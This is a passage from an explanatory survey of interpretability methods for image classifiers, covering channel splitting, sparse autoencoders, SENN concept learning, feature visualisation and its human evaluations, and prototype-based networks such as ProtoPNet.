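| mainly cauliflowers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

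Adding the two copies counts the shared input twice, so the network subtracts the correction, which restores the original weights of 2, 3 and 1. Hesse and colleagues did this for all the polysemantic channels they found in the layer. A copy's activation averaged 114% or 125% of the original channel's on images of its own class, and −9% or −21% on images of the other class, so each copy responded almost only to its own class.

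Each copy also has fewer inputs than the original, so its filter should be easier to read. But the method needs class labels and splits a channel into only two concepts at a time. It also assumes that different earlier channels carry different concepts. If the earlier channels mix concepts just as much, there may be no clean way to divide the weights.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and calculates how much each earlier unit contributed to each activation. It then clusters the inputs by these contributions and gives each cluster its own subunit with a share of the original weights. The subunits always add up to the original unit.

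DUNE works on fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions, so it could split a SENN's concepts, which the digit encoder computes in a fully connected layer. Suppose one set of channels makes a concept high for some 7s and another makes it high for some 2s. DUNE might divide the concept into two smaller ones that add up to the original value, each with its own readout maps. If one of these had a clear meaning and the original did not, the original would have been unclear because it mixed the two.

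### Sparse autoencoders for image models

Splitting deals with units individually, while a sparse autoencoder searches a whole layer for features. It takes the layer's activations as input, whereas the autoencoders described earlier take an image. It encodes these activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, then reconstructs the activations from that combination. In the toy example, it would ideally replace the two mixed units with three features, one each for clocks, canoes and cauliflowers.

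Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, the network with the readable curve detectors. Gorton found additional curve detectors that nobody had seen in single channels and that filled gaps in the known family. Researchers who looked only at single channels had therefore missed features that people could easily recognise.

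More recent tests have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared learned features with human labels for birds, such as belly pattern. They also used an image generator to change one property of a photograph, for example by adding spots to a plain breast. A feature that represents spots should activate when the spots appear.

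Klotz and colleagues tested autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features. In one common design, the larger versions matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edited images. Some of their features may have responded only to something that often appears with the labelled concept, such as a background. Classifiers trained directly on the image model's activations predicted the labels much better than the autoencoders' features did, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders had not fully separated into individual features.

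Interpretability scores can also be unreliable. Klotz and colleagues found that one widely used score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature most strongly, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could work out what a feature means. The model read captions for parts of images along with the feature's activations, and suggested a meaning. It then used that meaning to predict the feature's activations for other images. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

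In all 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, the autoencoders reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in the activations. But the average interpretability score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, and it did not correlate strongly with other common measures. Poor captions may explain some of the low scores. In a small survey on two features, human and language-model scores had a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.13 to 0.87). The reconstruction result matters for SENN because its loss rewards concepts for preserving information, which they can do well without meaning anything to a person.

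Another problem is that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the layer it explains. Bağcı and colleagues replaced the activations of DINOv2, a large image model, with reconstructions from several autoencoders. For all but one, classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to between 77.6% and 82.9%. The features of the remaining autoencoder scored worse than the original units on all three measures of interpretability. DUNE did not change the accuracy, and it did slightly better than the best autoencoder on a test of how well a short description predicts a unit's activation. However, its subunits are rarely inactive and can have negative values, and several may represent the same thing.

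### What went wrong with SENN's concepts?

Besides the concept for diagonal strokes, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could name at least one other, which they associated with stylised 2s. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, written by students, reports much less success with their own version. They struggled to find an example whose explanation made sense, and the few they found were not representative. Their version reached similar accuracy on MNIST, so the poor explanations did not come from a failure to learn the task. They caution that their results are not enough to call the original ones invalid.

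The students blame the way the concepts are learned. As mentioned earlier, sparsity does not stop one concept from mixing thickness with roundness, and a small example shows why. Suppose digits vary only in being thick or thin and round or straight, and all four combinations are equally common. Here are two possible sets of concepts:

| Digit | Active concepts in set A | Active concepts in set B |
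|---|---|---|
| thick and round | 1 | thick, round |
| thick and straight | 2 | thick |
| thin and round | 3 | round |
| thin and straight | 4 | none |

Both sets average one active concept per image, so a penalty on the number of active concepts is the same for both. Set B separates thickness from roundness, while every concept in set A mixes the two. A person could still describe set A, but with more properties the combinations would soon become hard to put into words.

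To separate such properties, the students replaced SENN's autoencoder with a variational autoencoder and called the result DiSENN. For each concept, this encoder outputs a bell curve of possible values instead of a single value. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{concept}} = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(h\mid x)\,\|\,p(h)\big)$$

Here *q* is the set of bell curves for image *x*, and *p* is a set of independent standard bell curves. The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far *q* is from *p*, and a larger β penalises the difference more heavily. This makes the concepts more likely to vary independently, as separate properties of a digit often do.

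This made the concepts easier to explore and produced the rows of gradually wider or more slanted digits described earlier. But some concepts still overlapped. In one row, a round blob opened into a 7 and then became a diagonal stroke, a change that is harder to name than width or slant. The students concluded that this had reduced the problem but not solved it.

VaeSENN, described in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, also separates style from content. It first trains an autoencoder whose decoder receives the digit's label, so the encoder's values only need to record style. A second autoencoder then learns the concepts. Its decoder receives the style values, so the concepts don't have to record slant or stroke position.

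The style values worked roughly as intended. Two of them appeared to rotate a 4, and another moved its horizontal line up or down. VaeSENN was about as accurate as SENN. Its concept values formed a smoother space than SENN's, and adding noise to them produced more recognisable digits, but its concepts were not clearly more distinct from one another. A smoother space makes a concept easier to explore, but the concept could still be a mixture. Neither project reports testing whether people could name its concepts.

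### Telling the two failures apart

If the filters behind a concept look like noise, four tests can help to show whether the display or the concept is at fault:

| Test | If only the display is unclear | If the concept is a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a channel | The same channels matter for all exemplars | Different channels matter for different groups of exemplars |
| View images across the whole range | One property changes steadily | The images have no single property in common |
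| Retrain from another seed | The concept returns, perhaps with different filters | The concept may not return |
| Change the concept and decode | One visible property changes | Several properties change together |

None of these tests is conclusive, because each has exceptions.

To remove a channel, one holds it at its average contribution, as before, but now recomputes the concept's value separately for each exemplar. If removing one channel lowers the value only for 7s and removing another lowers it only for 2s, the concept probably combines two things. But a clear concept can also use different channels for different images, as the InceptionV1 boundary detector does depending on which side the fine texture is on.

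A channel is not necessarily irrelevant if removing it barely changes the network's output, because other channels may do the same job. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 and found a feature that responded to church towers and to tall, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches. Flovik suggests that the network could still recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass and steeples. Removing related channels together would help to reveal whether they do the same job.

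Exemplars show only the highest values of a concept, so they can make it look clearer than it is. Fong and Vedaldi instead scored how well a channel marked a concept in each image, then chose images from every tenth of the range of scores. For dogs and aeroplanes, the best single channel produced sensible results only near the top of the range, while a combination of channels did so across most of it.

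For a SENN concept, one could sort the test digits by the concept's value and show a few from each tenth. The concept is easy to name if strokes gradually become more slanted from one tenth to the next, but probably not if the top tenth contains 7s and the next contains round 2s. The lowest values matter too, because a negative concept value reverses the effect of the relevance score.

A second training run may learn the same concepts in a different order or with the opposite sign. Concepts should therefore be matched across runs by how strongly their values correlate on the same images, not by their filters, since different filters can compute the same thing. If a concept returns with filters that look completely different, the appearance of any one set is weak evidence of what the concept means.

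A concept that reappears across training runs could still be a mixture, because the same data and design may produce the same mixture each time. A clear concept could also fail to reappear, because one run might encode digits by their strokes and another by their width and slant.

SENN already has a decoder, so one can encode a digit, change one concept value while keeping the others fixed, and decode the result. If the digit only becomes wider, the concept seems to represent width, but if it also becomes rounder and more slanted, the concept is probably a mixture of properties.

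In an ordinary SENN, the decoder may produce a meaningless picture if the changed concept values are unlike any it received in training, so the changes should keep them within the range found in real images. It also helps to run the decoded picture through the encoder again. If the encoder does not return roughly the chosen value for the concept, the picture is not reliable evidence of what the encoder measures.

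## Does generating an image for a filter show what it detects?

When researchers can't interpret a filter's weights, they usually look at an image generated for the filter instead. This method is called feature visualisation, and Voss and colleagues use it to label hidden filters.

A generated image depends on every step between the pixels and the unit, including the biases, ReLU and pooling, which a display of weights leaves out. For a SENN concept, one generated image would replace 230 small pictures. But the image also depends on the procedure used to generate it, and it shows only one extreme of the unit's response.

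### Climbing towards a higher activation

The procedure looks for the image *x* that maximises an activation minus a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big[s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen unit or concept, *R*(*x*) is large for images with some unwanted property, such as harsh contrast between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The image usually starts as random noise. The procedure then calculates how the expression in brackets would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps:

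$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

The number η is the step size. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) take 1,000 steps for each image in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They note that such a search finds only a local maximum, so a different starting image may lead to a different picture.

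The simplest case applies the hand-made edge filter, with columns of 1, 0 and −1, to one 3×3 patch of pixels between 0 and 1, with no penalty and no ReLU. The gradient is then the filter itself. If the patch starts as a uniform grey of 0.5, one step with η = 0.1 changes its columns to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and raises the sum from 0 to 0.6. After five steps, the columns are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the sum has reached its maximum of 3.

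The result correctly shows a bright column and a dark column. But the middle column is grey only because it started grey. If it had started as noise, it would still be noise, because the filter ignores it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) hides such leftovers by adding up the gradients from all the steps and making the parts of the image with small totals transparent.

The image also contains less information than the filter, because it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. The edge filter with weaker corners, whose left column is 0.37, 0.61, 0.37, eventually produces the same image, since every pixel with a positive weight ends at 1 and every pixel with a negative weight ends at 0. For a filter that acts directly on pixels, it is therefore better to display the weights, and feature visualisation is worth using only further into the network.

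### Where the noise comes from

In a deep network, the same procedure without a penalty tends to produce fine-grained static. Zhu and Cangelosi trace this to the gradient, which often has large components that change abruptly from one pixel to the next. In natural images, most changes are more gradual.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large increase in a filter's activation. A 224×224 greyscale image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose the gradient at each pixel is either 0.01 or −0.01, with the signs scattered irregularly. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that increases the activation is barely visible, but it raises the activation by about 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 10. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, rely on the same sensitivity.

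The unit does respond to the static, so the picture is accurate in that narrow sense and the calculation is not at fault. But the picture doesn't help explain how the unit responds to photographs or handwritten digits. Every remedy restricts the search to images that people can read, which adds something to the picture that did not come from the unit.

### Three ways to get a readable picture

When generating images for the features of a sparse autoencoder, Flovik penalised large pixel values and total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1, so the penalty favours broad shapes over thin stripes.

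Flovik also transformed the image at random before each step. Typical transformations are small shifts, rotations and changes of size. If the image contains one-pixel stripes, a shift by one pixel puts the bright stripes where the dark ones should be, so some steps weaken the stripes that others strengthened. The same shift barely affects a thick stroke.

**Frequencies.** Any image is a sum of striped waves, from broad to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its bright stripes lie. The procedure can adjust the magnitudes and phases instead of the pixels. The benefit comes from scaling up the broad waves, which are stronger in natural images, so that each step changes them more than the fine ones. If all waves are scaled equally, plain gradient steps produce exactly the same images as adjusting the pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's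 *Feature Visualization* (2017) combined this scaling with random transformations, and most of the tests described below used its method.

A stricter version from 2023, MACO, fixes all the magnitudes at those of typical natural images and changes only the phases, so it can move fine detail around but cannot add more. This doesn't guarantee a natural image, because scrambling the phases of a photograph leaves its magnitudes intact but turns it into a cloudy texture. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to picture what a group of neurons contributed to a prediction, therefore claims too much when it states that fixed magnitudes keep the image within the distribution of natural images.

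A learned image prior limits the search to images that a generator can produce. This gives the most natural pictures, but Görgün and colleagues object that a viewer can't tell what comes from the network under study and what comes from the generator. If a unit responds only to wheels, and the generator's training images rarely show a wheel without a car, the picture may show a whole car.

### One concept up, the others down

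The variant that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested for SENN subtracts the values of the other concepts from that of the chosen one, which might help select more distinctive images. Suppose one image gives two concepts the values 5 and 4, and another gives them 4 and 0. Maximising the first concept alone selects the first image, which also activates the second concept strongly. The variant scores the images 1 and 4, so it selects the second. Such overlap between concepts is likely because all concepts in a SENN's encoder share the same filters.

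Results for class scores support this. When Görgün and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the images that MACO had generated to maximise its class scores, the network assigned only 29.4% of them to the intended class. This can happen because an image that raises the intended class's score may raise another class's score even more.

The variant has its own weakness, however. If concept values can be negative, the procedure can succeed by pushing the other concepts down. With five concepts, an image that gives the chosen one a value of 1 and each of the others −10 scores 41. The picture would then mostly show what the other four concepts dislike. Zhu and Cangelosi avoid a similar problem when they visualise classes. They maximise the raw score of a class and not its probability, because the probability also rises when the other scores fall. For a SENN, a simple repair would be to subtract the other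 concepts only when they are above zero:

$$h_i(x) - \sum_{j\neq i}\max\big(0, h_j(x)\big)$$

Neither version avoids the problem of mixed concepts. If a concept has a high value for some 7s and some 2s, the picture may show whichever shape reaches the higher value, or a blend of the two. Starting the search from several images can reveal the mixture if the searches end at different peaks.

### Recent methods: matching and sampling

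Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to make the generated image less extreme. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest argument for this in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. The image that maximises *s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(*s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)), but the most probable image can be very untypical of that distribution. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but in practice every sequence has about 600 heads. The most probable image can be just as untypical because an image has many thousands of pixel values.

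On this reading, the penalty is a crude description of what images look like. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the generated image reflects both what activates the unit and what keeps the penalty low. Too much weight on total variation, for instance, makes any unit appear to respond to smooth shapes.

Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples instead of looking for a maximum. It aims for the distribution

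$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image according to a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step. Suppose that 90% of ordinary images leave a unit at 0 and 10% activate it at 3. With β = 1, the second group's share rises from 10% to about 69%, since *e*³ is about 20. Static that has almost no chance of occurring under *p* remains very rare unless its activation is enormous. At each step of the generation, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished image will look like, calculates how to raise the unit's activation and nudges the image that way.

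Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features of DINOv3, a large image model. Four people and two language models viewed sets of four generated images without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated how clear the shared content was from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a generator through text prompts. Activation levels were similar across the methods, so weaker activation does not explain why the EnergyDPS images were clearer.

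But these scores measure how clear the images seem, not whether the descriptions are correct. A diffusion model trained on photographs is designed to make recognisable things. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural.

*VITAL* instead uses real images as a reference. For a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues collect the image patches that activate it most. They adjust the generated image until the channels in several layers have a similar spread of activations for the generated image and the real patches. The method sorts the values before comparing them, so their positions don't matter. If a channel has the values 0, 0, 1 and 5 for a real patch, the method penalises a generated image with 5, 5, 5 and 5, even though it activates the channel more. This discourages the repeated eyes and beaks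 that fill many older visualisations. The method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, to keep out irrelevant background such as the grass around a bird.

The class images from *VITAL* are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, correctly classified 66.6% of the images generated for ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated the images more highly and described the classes more accurately.

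The evidence for hidden units is weaker. Participants rated how well a generated image matched the patches that most activated the unit, but *VITAL* had used such patches as its target. A good match therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but is weaker evidence that the image adds anything to the patches.

### Can people predict a unit from its picture?

A better test is whether a generated image helps someone predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people reference images for a channel in InceptionV1, followed by two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that hardly activated it. Participants had to choose the photograph that activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.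 The reference images were either generated images or exemplars, which the researchers intended as a simple baseline.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| generated | 82% ± 4 |
| exemplars | 92% ± 2 |
| none | close to 50% |

The generated images helped, but the baseline exemplars helped more. Participants were also more confident with exemplars and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. This main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 replicated the result and found no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew about convolutional networks. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the randomly chosen channels were unusually hard. Channels picked because their generated images looked clear gave slightly better results, but the difference was not significant.

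Exemplars have an advantage here because they are photographs, like the new images. If a channel detects fur and all its exemplars are dogs, a participant can choose the photograph of a dog without having noticed the fur. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO that removes this shortcut. Its 174 participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which would activate the unit more. A control group saw no visualisation. Both the kind of visualisation and the network affected how often people were right. However, the units came from the output layer, where each stands for a known class, so the result may not apply to hidden channels or unnamed concepts.

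In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Each participant had 18 reference images per task, nine that activated the unit strongly and nine that did so weakly. With exemplars, people chose correctly about 80% of the time in all nine models. They did worse with generated images in every model where the two were compared.

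One of these models was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Fine static affects such a network less, so its generated images should be cleaner. People did score significantly higher with them than with images from the ordinary ResNet-50, but exemplars still helped far more.

In the standard task, the two photographs are the ones that activate the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with photographs from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. Accuracy with generated images fell close to chance, even though the stronger photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of the collection did. Accuracy with exemplars also dropped sharply.

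Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, which makes it less likely that a unit does one thing at the very top of its range and another just below. More likely, people had learned to recognise the peak and little else. This matters for a SENN because its prediction for every digit uses the concept's value, and most digits give values far from the peak.

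### Newer measurements

Even the scores in the easy version may be too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, noticed that participants can succeed by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be right, whatever the unit detects. They therefore replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but participants still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

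Elimination might also explain some of the advantage of exemplars, since a photograph of corn is easier to rule out after seeing real corn than after seeing a generated pattern. It can't explain all of it, because exemplars also did better in one condition of the 2020 study where there was nothing to eliminate. Participants in that condition saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and they chose correctly 65% of the time with a generated image and 73% with an exemplar.

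Instead of asking people to choose between two photographs, Colin and colleagues asked them to click on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active and, in a separate task, to describe the feature in words. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants on six vision transformers. The median score for clicking ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the model, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

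These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the generated image helped on its own, because every participant also saw nine exemplars and heat maps of where the feature was active in them. People can also feel that they understand a picture when they don't. Participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, yet this model had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between descriptions.

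### Do generated images take the same route through the network?

The human tests measure what people learn from an image, whereas Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the network processes a generated image in the same way as a real one. If a generated image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

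They used the 2017 method to generate images for the output units of InceptionV1, where each unit's class is known. At every layer, they compared the activations for the generated image with those for photographs by correlating the units' rankings by activation. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

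The generated images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a generated image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity increased only in the last third.

Generated images differ from photographs in how they activate both the early and middle layers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a mismatch is expected for low-level features, because a generated image has odd colours and no ordinary background, so its edges and textures differ too. But units in the middle layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, so a generated cat image should have something in common with photographs of cats there. The generated image seems to reach a high score at the output largely by a different route through the network.

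The check is also limited to one method and one network. It uses the output layer, which is furthest from the pixels, so the routes have more room to diverge than they would for a channel in the second layer. An image that isolates one feature will also lack much of what a photograph contains. *VITAL* would probably do better because it matches activations in earlier layers directly, but a good score would be less impressive for the same reason. Geirhos and colleagues regard passing the check as necessary but not sufficient, so a method that passes may still mislead.

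They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter the images generated for its filters while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues proved that there is a limit to how much a better procedure could fix. They assumed that feature visualisation works perfectly, giving the exact images that activate a unit most and least, along with both activations. They asked whether this is enough to predict the unit's activation for some other image.

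A unit's activation can be plotted on a graph with all possible images lined up along the horizontal axis. A perfect visualisation gives two points on this graph, for example an activation of 0 at the left edge and 1 at the right edge. Two very different curves can pass through both points. The first stays near 0 and rises steeply just before the right edge. The second rises steeply just after the left edge and then stays near 1. Halfway along, the first curve is near 0 and the second is near 1, so someone who knows only the two points can do no better than guess 0.5, and will be wrong by about half the range.

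The theorem generalises this drawing to any unit and any rule that predicts activations from the two extreme images. There is always another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the activation range on some image. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than that, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error. A second theorem shows that one can't reliably tell from the extremes whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

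Both results hold for neural networks in general, even if one knows that the unit's activation never decreases as its inputs grow. But it does help to know a strict enough limit on how quickly the activation can change from one image to a similar one.

More surprisingly, the problem remains for units that only multiply and add. Take two pixels *p* and *q* between 0 and 1, and two units:

$$f = 0.99p + 0.01q \qquad\qquad g = 0.01p + 0.99q$$

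Both *f* and *g* are lowest when the two pixels are dark and highest when both are bright, with activations of 0 and 1, so their visualisations are identical. For a bright *p* and a dark *q*, however, *f* is 0.99 and *g* is 0.01. As with the edge filters earlier, the picture loses the sizes of the weights. Displaying the weights, 0.99 and 0.01, would distinguish the units and let a reader predict both activations exactly for every image. So a filter can explain more than the best possible generated image, but unfortunately only when there is no ReLU between the layers.

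The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the method can still be useful. A unit with misleading extremes could exist, and the extremes alone would not reveal it, but only experiments can show how often trained networks contain such units. People who chose correctly 82% of the time had clearly learned something about ordinary channels. Researchers can also look at more than the two images available to the person in the theorem.

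### Pictures as hypotheses

Researchers who use feature visualisation rarely claim that a generated image is enough to show what a filter detects. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues criticise the method but still call it a useful tool. They recommend using it to explore a network, not to confirm a claim, and always together with real images from the dataset.

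Generated images can also help the viewer decide which of the exemplars' shared properties matters to the unit, which is guesswork from the exemplars alone. Optimisation favours only properties that raise the activation, unless a penalty or an image generator introduces others. Zhu and Cangelosi argue in favour of the method that it can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause.

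Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show why such a check is needed even when a concept already has a name. They trained simple classifiers to find 148 named concepts, such as "dog" or "building", in the activations of ResNet-50. The classifiers were right 81% of the time on average. For each concept, the researchers then trained a second classifier with no images of the concept, using instead images that the first had wrongly accepted. The second classifiers were still right 74% of the time. A classifier for horses may therefore rely heavily on whatever tends to surround horses, and this would not be apparent from its accuracy. To find out what each classifier has learned, the researchers therefore look at generated images, exemplars and maps of where a concept is active side by side.

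The best example of a hypothesis that held up under testing is that certain filters in InceptionV1 detect curves. The other tests described earlier are enough to support this conclusion without the generated images.

Much the same approach would take little effort with a SENN concept for digits. Suppose the concept's generated image has a horizontal stroke near the top, and its exemplars are mostly 7s. The concept might measure the stroke or the whole 7. Erasing the stroke from real 7s and drawing it onto other digits would help show which. If the concept's value falls when the stroke is erased and rises when it is added, the stroke is the better explanation.

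Following the harder version of the human test, one can also use the hypothesis to predict which of two ordinary digits, neither with an extreme value, has the higher value. If the predictions fail, the generated image has described only the top of the concept's range. Because the encoder is small, one can also look for the stroke in the weights. A strong channel for horizontal edges, with a readout map that is positive along the top, would support the hypothesis with evidence that does not depend on an image generator or penalty.

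## Do prototypes and example images explain a concept better?

In the tests described earlier, people predicted a channel's activation better from real photographs than from generated images. A real image can play two roles in an explanation, as an exemplar or as a prototype. An exemplar illustrates a concept after training, so deleting it from the dataset would not change the trained network's predictions. A prototype is part of the network itself. The network compares every new image with the prototype and computes its prediction from the result, so changing the prototype can change the prediction.

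### What a grid of exemplars shows

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explain each SENN concept with a small grid of exemplars. In their MNIST example, the concept they associate with diagonal strokes strongly supports the predictions for two different digits. Both digits contain such a stroke, which supports this interpretation. For the second digit, the concept for stylised 2s also matters, and it counts against the label predicted for the first digit. On CIFAR10, the images in each grid mostly share colours and patterns, such as stripes and vertical lines. When the model mistook a deer for a ship, the blue background counted as evidence against "deer" in the explanation. Changing the background would test this.

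Showing only the images with the highest values can make a concept look clearer than it is. Suppose a concept has values of 5.0 to 5.3 for a few dozen 7s and 4.9 for several hundred 2s. A grid of the top nine exemplars would contain only 7s, so a viewer wouldn't see that the value is almost as high for many more 2s.

The grids also rank images by the concept's value *h*, although the concept's effect on a prediction is θ*h*, where θ is the relevance score. The concept contributes 0.5 to the prediction for an image with *h* = 5 and θ = 0.1, but 2 for an image with *h* = 2 and θ = 1. A second grid, ranked by θ*h* for one label, would show the images whose predictions the concept affects most. It would require almost no extra computation, since the model already computes both numbers.

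### Prototypes for whole digits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, made the reference cases part of the calculation. Their MNIST network works as follows:

1. An encoder with four convolutional layers turns the image into 40 numbers.
2. The network computes the squared distance between these 40 numbers and each of 15 prototypes, which are also lists of 40 numbers.
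3. It multiplies the 15 distances by learned weights and adds the results, giving one score per digit.
4. For display, a decoder turns each prototype into a picture.

In SENN's terms, each concept is a distance to a prototype, and the relevance scores are the same for every image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention such concepts as an option and describe their own design as a generalisation.

The loss contains the usual classification and reconstruction terms, plus two that involve the prototypes. With *f* for the encoder, *m* prototypes $p_j$ and *n* training images $x_i$, these are

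$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i\lVert p_j-f(x_i)\rVert^2 \qquad R_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j\lVert f(x_i)-p_j\rVert^2$$

The term $R_1$ pulls each prototype towards some training image, so that its decoded picture looks real. $R_2$ pulls each training image towards some prototype, so that the prototypes spread out over the data. When Li and colleagues removed $R_1$ in a test on rendered car pictures, the prototypes no longer looked like cars. When they removed only $R_2$, some prototypes were nearly identical to each other.

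The network classified 99.22% of MNIST test digits correctly. An ordinary convolutional network of similar size reached 99.23%, so using prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task. Most of the decoded prototypes look like clean handwritten digits, including three 6s with differently shaped loops.

Decoded prototypes can also show what the encoder ignores. A network trained to sort pictures of cars by viewing angle produced decoded prototypes that all had the same average colour, and Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to disregard colour. An exemplar could not show this, because a real car always has a particular colour.

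The weights take more care to read because they multiply distances, so a strongly negative weight for a digit means that the prototype supports it. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the label "0". An image at a squared distance of 2 from this prototype loses about 51 points from its score for "0", while an image at a squared distance of 0.1 loses only about 2.6.

One prototype looks like a 2 but has weights of −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8". Li and colleagues point out that it would look like a 7 without its tail and like an 8 if two of its ends were joined. This explanation is plausible, but nobody could have guessed the weights from the picture, so a prototype display needs to include the weights as well as the picture.

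### ProtoPNet and parts of images

A bird's head may resemble one photograph and its wing another, which a single distance between whole images can't express. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, therefore compare parts of images. Their network, ProtoPNet, starts with the convolutional layers of a standard photograph classifier, which turn a 224×224 image into a 7×7 grid. Each grid position holds a list of, say, 128 numbers, one per channel. A prototype is a list of the same length, and the network compares it with all 49 positions.

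For a position with values *z* and a prototype *p*, the similarity is

$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant, for example 0.0001, that keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. Suppose there are only two channels, the prototype is (0.4, 0.2) and the image has three positions:

| Position | Values | Squared distance | Similarity |
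|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.50 | 1.10 |

ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity, here 4.61, so the prototype may appear anywhere in the image. A perfect match would score 9.21.

Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its filters and prototypes together. The loss combines a classification term, a term that pulls each training image towards a prototype of its own class, and a term that pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the values at the most similar position in any training image of the same class. The third stage changes only the final weights. The weight between a prototype and its own class starts at 1, and its weights to all other classes start at −0.5. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards 0.

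Projection makes the prototypes displayable. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype as a convolutional filter that has to be identical to a piece of some training image, as the network encodes it. Its 128 weights would mean nothing on screen, but the display can show the part of the training image where exactly those values occur. This avoids the problem of unnamed input channels for one layer, but all the earlier layers remain hard to read.

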